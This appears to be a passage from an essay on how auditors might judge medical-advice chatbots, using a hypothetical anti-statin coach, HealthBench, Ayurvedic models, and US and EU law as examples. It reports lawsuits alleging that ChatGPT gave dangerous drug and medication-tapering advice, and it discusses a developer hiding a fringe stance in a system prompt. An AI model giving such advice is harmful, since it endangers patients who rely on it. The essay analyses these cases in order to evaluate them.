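This separates the ulcer case from the vaccine case better than counting how many experts hold each view. In the early 1980s, when specialists generally blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, proposed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* causes most of them. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. If he and Warren were right, killing the bacteria should stop ulcers from coming back, which any patient could notice.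 In a 1993 trial by Enno Hentschel and colleagues, ulcers returned within a year in 8% of patients who had received antibiotics and 86% of those who had not. An American consensus conference endorsed antibiotic treatment in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Many believers in a link between vaccines and autism blamed thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and predicted that autism diagnoses would fall once it was removed. Manufacturers had removed it from nearly all routine childhood vaccines in the United States by 2001, but diagnoses kept rising. Many believers then blamed other ingredients or the number of vaccines.

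*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople can't apply criteria like Goldman's well enough to settle a real dispute, because doing so takes the expertise they lack. This objection is fair when the auditor is judging arguments and credentials, but weaker when the evidence is an outcome, such as whether an ulcer came back. However, such evidence may take ten years to arrive, and the auditor has to score the tool now.

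### Models for Chinese and Ayurvedic medicine

The hardest cases are tools built on a whole medical tradition. In November 2025 the Indian project BharatGen presented AyurParam, a model fine-tuned on classical Ayurvedic texts and clinical guidance in English and Hindi. Ayurveda is a traditional Indian system that explains illness largely as an imbalance between three bodily principles. Researchers in China have built similar models for Chinese medicine, such as BianCang.

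Most specialists in conventional medicine reject the theories behind Ayurveda and traditional Chinese medicine. But India has several hundred thousand registered Ayurvedic practitioners, with their own degrees and a government ministry, and China's state hospitals offer traditional treatment. The theories are mainstream if practitioners of these traditions count as the qualified specialists, but fringe if only conventional doctors and scientists do. Counting specialists can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about who qualifies as one. The legal tests have a similar difficulty, since courts usually compare practitioners with others in their own field.

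The World Health Organization (WHO) doesn't settle the question either, because its support for studying and regulating traditional medicine isn't a finding that any particular remedy works. Its member states adopted a traditional medicine strategy for 2025 to 2034 that calls for stronger evidence, better regulation and the integration of safe and effective practices into health systems. In July 2025 the WHO and two other UN agencies published a brief on uses of AI in traditional medicine. When the WHO added traditional diagnoses to its international classification of diseases, it likewise explained that including them was not an endorsement.

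BharatGen compared AyurParam with other models on exam questions about Ayurveda. A high score would show that a model can reproduce what Ayurvedic textbooks teach, just as agreement with a tumour board showed that Watson's recommendations matched the board's usual choices. The score would not show whether the treatments help.

It helps to score each claim separately instead of the tradition as a whole. If a user asks how Ayurveda explains joint pain, the right reference is an Ayurvedic textbook. If the tool tells a user with type 1 diabetes that a herb can replace insulin, that is a claim about what will happen to the patient, so it has to be checked against evidence from patients. The claim is false, and official recognition of Ayurveda doesn't make it safer.

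Judging claims separately is also fairer to the traditions. The malaria drug artemisinin came from a plant that Tu Youyou's team investigated after searching old Chinese medical texts, and it passed the same kinds of tests as any other drug. But Robert Saper and colleagues reported in 2008 that about a fifth of 193 Ayurvedic products sold online contained lead, mercury or arsenic. A tool that recommends such products without a warning fails on safety, even if everything it says about their traditional use is correct.

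### Would these tests have silenced Marshall and Warren?

The founder's objection still needs an answer. An auditor in 1985 who scored advice tools by counting the specialists who agreed with them would have marked down a tool that correctly told ulcer patients to take antibiotics. Wikipedia openly accepts this consequence. Its guideline acknowledges that specialists once rejected plate tectonics, but says Wikipedia is "not a crystal ball" and should describe the current state of knowledge.

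The usual reply is that an advice tool does a different job from a scientist. Marshall published his hypothesis for other specialists to attack, and researchers then tested it on consenting patients, with a control group. The statin coach's users don't know they are testing a hypothesis. If one of them stops the drug and has a heart attack, the developers will probably never hear of it, so nobody learns anything even if the hypothesis is wrong. A popular coach can also give the same advice to thousands of people.

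This reply is convincing about what a tool should recommend, but following the consensus can still do harm. A popular tool that followed the textbooks in 1985 would have kept thousands of people on acid-lowering drugs while their ulcers kept recurring. A tool that used the race coefficient would have helped delay transplants. Tools that all follow the same guidelines will repeat the same mistakes, and a scoring system that penalizes any mention of dissent would make those mistakes harder to correct.

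The auditor should score what the tool recommends separately from how it describes the disagreement. A good tool in 1985 would have recommended the standard ulcer treatment and added that two Australian doctors suspected a bacterium was the cause, that most specialists doubted it, and that nobody had yet tested the idea properly. That answer would have passed all four tests while still mentioning the theory that turned out to be right.

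An auditor should also date the reference. If they scored a kidney tool in 2019, they should record which guidelines applied then and score the tool again when the guidelines change. There is a separate dispute over who is entitled to choose the guidelines.

The founder of the statin coach could use the same approach. His coach could recommend that heart attack survivors stay on their statins, say that the founder disagrees, and give his reasons along with the evidence against them. His view would still be fringe, but users would know that it was his and what they risked by following it.

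## Who should set the standard for the audit?

Every audit of the statin coach needs a reference standard, the answers or judgements against which the auditor scores the tool. The coach's founder can fairly ask who chose that standard. The auditor could take it from a government agency, a professional society, a panel of clinicians, the developers' own published policy, or the patients concerned. On statins after a heart attack, everyone except the developers would probably give much the same answer, but on many other subjects, whether a tool passes depends on which source the auditor chooses.

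### Government health agencies

Agencies have a legal duty to protect the public, and drug regulators see trial data that companies never publish. The agencies' advice is free to read, and an auditor who uses it can't easily be accused of picking sympathetic experts.

If the audit uses official advice as its standard, that standard can change with the government, as the CDC's page on vaccines and autism did without any new evidence of a link. Governments within one country can also disagree. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations, so a chatbot's answer could be right by a state's standard and wrong by the CDC's.

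An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing agencies in several countries. If five agree and a sixth changes its position without citing new studies, the auditor has good reason to keep the position of the five. This works less well where countries differ for defensible reasons such as cost. Watson for Oncology's advice on colon cancer, for example, matched American guidelines much more closely than Dutch ones.

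### Professional societies

A new government can't replace a medical society's leaders, and the society's members treat the patients the advice is about. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept its position on vaccines when the CDC changed its own. In August 2025, the academy published recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines for young children that differed from the CDC's.

But a society can give confident advice on thin evidence. In 2000 the same academy advised parents of children at high risk of allergies not to give them peanuts until age three. It withdrew this advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In 2015 George Du Toit and colleagues published a trial in which 640 high-risk infants either ate peanut regularly or avoided it. By age five, 17.2% of those who avoided peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of those who ate it.

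An auditor who used the American Academy of Pediatrics' standard in 2005 would have marked down a tool for recommending peanuts for infants, which turned out to be the better advice. A GRADE rating would have shown that the evidence behind the academy's standard was weak.

### Panels of clinicians

Guidelines rarely cover the exact reply a chatbot gives, but a panel of clinicians can judge it directly. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. GPT-4.1 scores the answers on about 48,000 criteria, such as whether the chatbot told someone with chest pain to seek emergency care. Its scores matched the doctors' judgments about as often as the doctors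 agreed with each other.

The doctors often disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite agreement rates of 55% to 75% from OpenAI's own evaluation. They also analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 of the doctors on whether an answer met a criterion. In 29,511 cases, more than one doctor applied the same criterion to the same answer, and they reached different verdicts in 22.5% of those cases.

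Chance alone would produce a good deal of the agreement. The doctors said yes 77% of the time, so two doctors who answered at random at that rate would agree in a share of cases equal to

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

The doctors were unanimous in about 77.5% of cases. Most cases had only two doctors, so their rate of agreement was roughly 13 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

This matters less for flagrant fringe advice than for borderline answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found that doctors mostly agreed about clearly good or clearly bad answers and split on those in between. That pattern is partly a result of their method, because they used the same votes to measure an answer's quality, and doctors can't disagree much about an answer that nearly all of them pass. They also found that missing context in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical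 uncertainty had no detectable effect. An auditor may therefore get steadier verdicts by giving the panel complete cases, although missing context explained only a small part of the disagreement.

A general score can also hide a belief about one subject. If 50 of the 5,000 conversations concerned statins and the coach failed all of them, its average would fall by only about 1%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) makes the related criticism that good averages on HealthBench concealed worst-case scores about a third lower.

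OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), the benchmark has 525 tasks, which the company selected from 15,079 candidates with the help of 190 physicians in 50 countries. At least three physicians reviewed each task. Researchers were still using it in November, for example in *InclusionMed* (2026).

On this test, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The model may have written better answers, but a doctor who writes a sound, short reply also loses points for every item it leaves out that another doctor wanted to see. OpenMFM's breakdown fits both explanations. The gap was widest in writing and documentation (64.1 to 32.1) and much narrower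 in advice on patients' care (51.0 to 42.7).

The main weakness of any panel is that somebody has to choose its members. OpenAI chose the doctors and the grading model, then ranked its own products. The statin founder could similarly convene ten doctors who share his view. To avoid this, an auditor could draw names at random from a public register of cardiologists and publish the selection rule before anyone sees the answers.

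### The developer's declared standard

The developers could also publish their own standard and ask the auditor to check only whether the tool meets it. This would allow a tool that explains Ayurveda, and no outside body would have to decide who is right about medicine. The audit would also catch an AI coach that promises to follow cardiology guidelines and then discourages statins.

An audit against only the developer's declared standard would not catch a coach that openly promises to discourage statins. For example, Sally's near-perfect score on its own company's protocol shows that the training worked, but not that the diet is effective. An auditor can use the declared standard to find broken promises, but needs a second standard to find bad advice.

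### Patients and users

*Epistemic Injustice* (2007), by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, provides one of the best arguments for including patients. It describes testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credence because of a prejudice about the kind of person who is speaking. This wrongs the speaker and deprives the listener of knowledge. Fricker also describes a second kind of injustice, in which people struggle to explain an experience because their society has no concept for it, as happened to women who suffered sexual harassment before it had a name.

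In 2017 Charlotte Blease, Havi Carel and Keith Geraghty argued that negative stereotypes lead some doctors to discount what patients with ME/CFS report. An auditor who relied only on such doctors might have marked down a tool for warning these patients that exertion could make them worse. Long COVID is a more recent example. Patients described and named it in the spring of 2020, when the official advice was generally that people with mild infections recovered in about two weeks.

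Fricker's argument is about unjustified doubt, so it doesn't require anyone to accept every claim a patient makes. A woman with ME/CFS knows better than her doctor how she felt the day after exercising, but she can't tell from this what causes the illness. Parents may truthfully report that their child's first signs of autism followed a vaccination. These signs often become noticeable at about the age when children receive the vaccine, so many parents would notice that sequence even if the vaccine had no effect on autism.

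Patient groups may also be unrepresentative, and they have interests of their own. Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported in 2017 that at least 83% of 104 large American patient organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Patients' evidence is strongest on what an illness and its treatment are like and which mistakes they would find hardest to live with.

### How much evidence is enough?

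Those mistakes matter to the standard because an auditor has to decide how certain to be before failing a tool. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face this decision whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

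Suppose a chatbot tells pregnant women that a certain herbal tea is safe. Two auditors read the same studies and agree that there is a 5% chance that the tea causes miscarriages. Let p be the probability that the advice is dangerous, M the harm of passing dangerous advice, and F the harm of failing safe advice. An auditor who wants to minimise expected harm should fail the answer if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

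which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

The first auditor considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The second considers it nine times as bad, because needless warnings frighten women and lead them to ignore important ones.

| | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | 99 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Fails an answer if the chance of danger exceeds | 1% | 10% |
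| "This tea is safe" (5% chance of danger) | Fail | Pass |
| "Stop your statin" after a heart attack (say 99%) | Fail | Fail |

Rereading the studies they share would not settle their disagreement about the tea. But value judgements make the most difference where the evidence is uncertain, so the statin founder can't use this disagreement to excuse his coach. To approve the coach's advice to heart attack survivors, an auditor would have to consider a false alarm more than 99 times as bad as a miss.

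Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report the probabilities and leave the decisions to others. An auditor could follow this advice by publishing the 5% without a verdict, but an app store would still have to decide whether to list the chatbot.

Heather Douglas replied to this kind of objection in 2000 by showing that value judgements also enter earlier, when researchers collect and describe their evidence. In one of her examples, a study of the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. Somebody scoring the statin coach has to make similar decisions, such as whether "talk to your doctor about your heart" counts as a warning about heart attacks. Even the usual sample-size formula contains a value judgement, because it allows a higher chance of missing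 a real difference than of raising a false alarm.

It seems fair that the people a mistake would harm should have some say in the threshold. For the coach, these are mainly patients, who could have another heart attack, and developers, who could lose their reputation over a false accusation. NICE, the English guideline body, already includes lay members on its committees. An auditor could ask clinicians to estimate the probabilities and a mixed group to weigh the harms, then publish its verdict at each of several thresholds.

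### Correcting the advice or disclosing the stance

Once the coach has failed the audit, its developers could remove the statin sentence from the system prompt. Or they could keep the advice and tell users, "The makers of this coach believe that most people should not take statins. Most cardiologists disagree."

Correction protects people who never read notices, but it is riskier than disclosure if the standard is wrong, because every corrected tool will repeat the error. Disclosure leaves the dissenting advice available and lets users decide, but it helps only if the notice changes how much they rely on the tool.

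Experiments on other kinds of advice give little reason to rely on disclosure. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to $24, possibly because they felt the warning entitled them to exaggerate. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate, and their guesses rose from about $17 to $18.

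In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages arguing for various policies, and used labels to tell some of them that an AI was the author. The messages changed people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed them. The labels only identified the author, so a notice disclosing a bias about statins might work better.

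Supplements are a closer comparison, because American labels that make certain health claims must state that the FDA has not evaluated those claims. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research on these disclaimers in 2015 and concluded that they do not reliably communicate their message.

No published experiment seems to have tested a health chatbot that discloses its developer's fringe view. Researchers could easily run one by randomly assigning people to the original coach, the coach with a notice disclosing the view, or a corrected coach, then asking what they would do about their tablets. Nobody should run it on real heart attack survivors, but volunteers could answer for an imaginary patient.

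Some invented figures illustrate how much might depend on the audit's result. Suppose 10,000 heart attack survivors use the coach and it persuades 800 of them to stop their statin for five years. Over that time, the drug typically prevents about one major vascular event for every ten such patients, so the advice would cause about 80 events. If a notice made a quarter of the 800 ignore the advice, about 60 events would remain. Correcting the advice would prevent nearly all 80.

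Correction therefore looks like a better remedy than disclosure for a fringe view that could cause serious harm. Disclosure suits minority and contested views, where the auditor has less reason to trust any one standard and users lose less by choosing for themselves.

### What American law allows

The US government has so far relied mostly on disclosure. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents.

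The Office of Management and Budget's guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), came out on 11 December 2025. It lets agencies ask companies that build on another company's model about the system prompts, fine-tuning and filters they use themselves, which is much of what an auditor of the statin coach would want to know. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its contracting officers in May. The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

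These rules cover only what the federal government buys. They leave each agency to judge whether a model is truthful, so their standard can also change with the government. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, which is a contested political judgement.

#### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wants to apply a similar idea to products for the public. In July 2026 it published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The FTC would treat it as deceptive to steer a system's answers towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of what users reasonably expect, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Another law firm, Reed Smith, says companies could avoid this by disclosing their objectives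 repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. The FTC could plausibly object to the coach's hidden sentence, but it might accept the same sentence in a prominent notice.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the policy would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making the agency an "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". State Attorneys General (2026) objected that AI models are already biased, so changing their answers can remove a bias as well as add one. This objection is sound, because an auditor who compares the coach with its base model learns only what the developers changed, and needs an outside standard to tell whether the change was an improvement.

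Under an older part of consumer law, the FTC requires companies to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for their health claims. In its 2022 guidance, the FTC says this generally means randomised controlled trials in people. In 2015 a federal appeals court largely upheld the FTC's order against POM Wonderful, which had advertised pomegranate juice as a way to treat or prevent heart disease and prostate cancer.

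The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, so sincerity is no defence. That makes this law better suited than a fraud law to developers who believe their own claims. But it concerns commercial claims, and the statin team sells nothing. The FTC also generally has no power over genuine non-profits, such as the one that published the downloadable version of Enoch.

#### *Chiles v. Salazar*

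A state might go further and try to ban the bad advice itself, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* made this much harder. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who offered only talk therapy, challenged a 2019 state law against conversion therapy, which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. On 31 March 2026 the court ruled 8–1 in her favour. It held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint, because she could support a client's gender transition but could not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The court sent the case back to the lower courts because they had not examined the law strictly enough.

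Colorado had argued that states may forbid substandard care even when the care consists of words. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered for the majority that medical consensus changes. American psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and Colorado's reasoning would have let a state ban counsellors from affirming gay clients at that time. He wrote that the prevailing standard of care "cannot mark the outer boundary of what they may say tomorrow".

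Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling could weaken states' authority over medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). In a passage quoted by CAFE, she wrote that the ruling might make speech-based treatments "effectively unregulatable". Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but noted that a law that didn't favour one viewpoint would raise a harder question.

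If the coach's answers count as its founder's speech, a state that banned chatbots from discouraging statins but allowed them to recommend the drugs would probably face the same objection. Courts have not settled whether they do. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

The ruling still allows malpractice suits, because a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. It also doesn't restrict private auditors. The First Amendment limits governments, so a medical society or an app store can fail a tool for its viewpoint on statins.

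#### Implied licences and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Colorado conceded in *Chiles* that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden counsellors to give. A chatbot has no licence either, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits wording in an AI tool or its advertising that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. The state's professional licensing boards enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. It could affect the many custom GPTs that call themselves doctors or therapists, but the statin coach would comply as long as it didn't present itself as a cardiologist.

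A family filed one of the first lawsuits to use this law, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that on the day their son Samuel Nelson overdosed, ChatGPT recommended that he mix Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug.

Several others followed:

- In July a Florida man named Winters accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports. He also alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers "faded" with prolonged use, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. If so, a notice at the start of a conversation may not be enough.
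- CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes an October suit by David Rosenthal, who says that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses before he was hospitalised in 2025. California's new law was not yet in force then.
- Also in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

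No court seems to have decided any of these cases yet, and nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI's staff believed the advice. The cases are relevant because a court can hold a company responsible for an injury without determining what anyone believed. A heart attack survivor who stopped his statin on the coach's advice could bring a similar claim, though he would have to show that the drug would probably have prevented his second attack.

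### How European law differs

European law can require evidence before a tool reaches patients. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as guiding an individual patient's treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For all these classes, an independent certification body must assess the manufacturer's compliance, including its clinical evidence. The founder would then need data to support telling heart attack survivors to stop their statins, but the trial evidence favours continuing them.

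The rules may become looser, as the European Commission proposed simplifying them in December 2025, including how they classify software. They also depend on the manufacturer's declared purpose. The statin team could describe its coach as general information about a healthy lifestyle. The authorities would then have to show that a tool telling individual users what to do about their tablets has a medical purpose.
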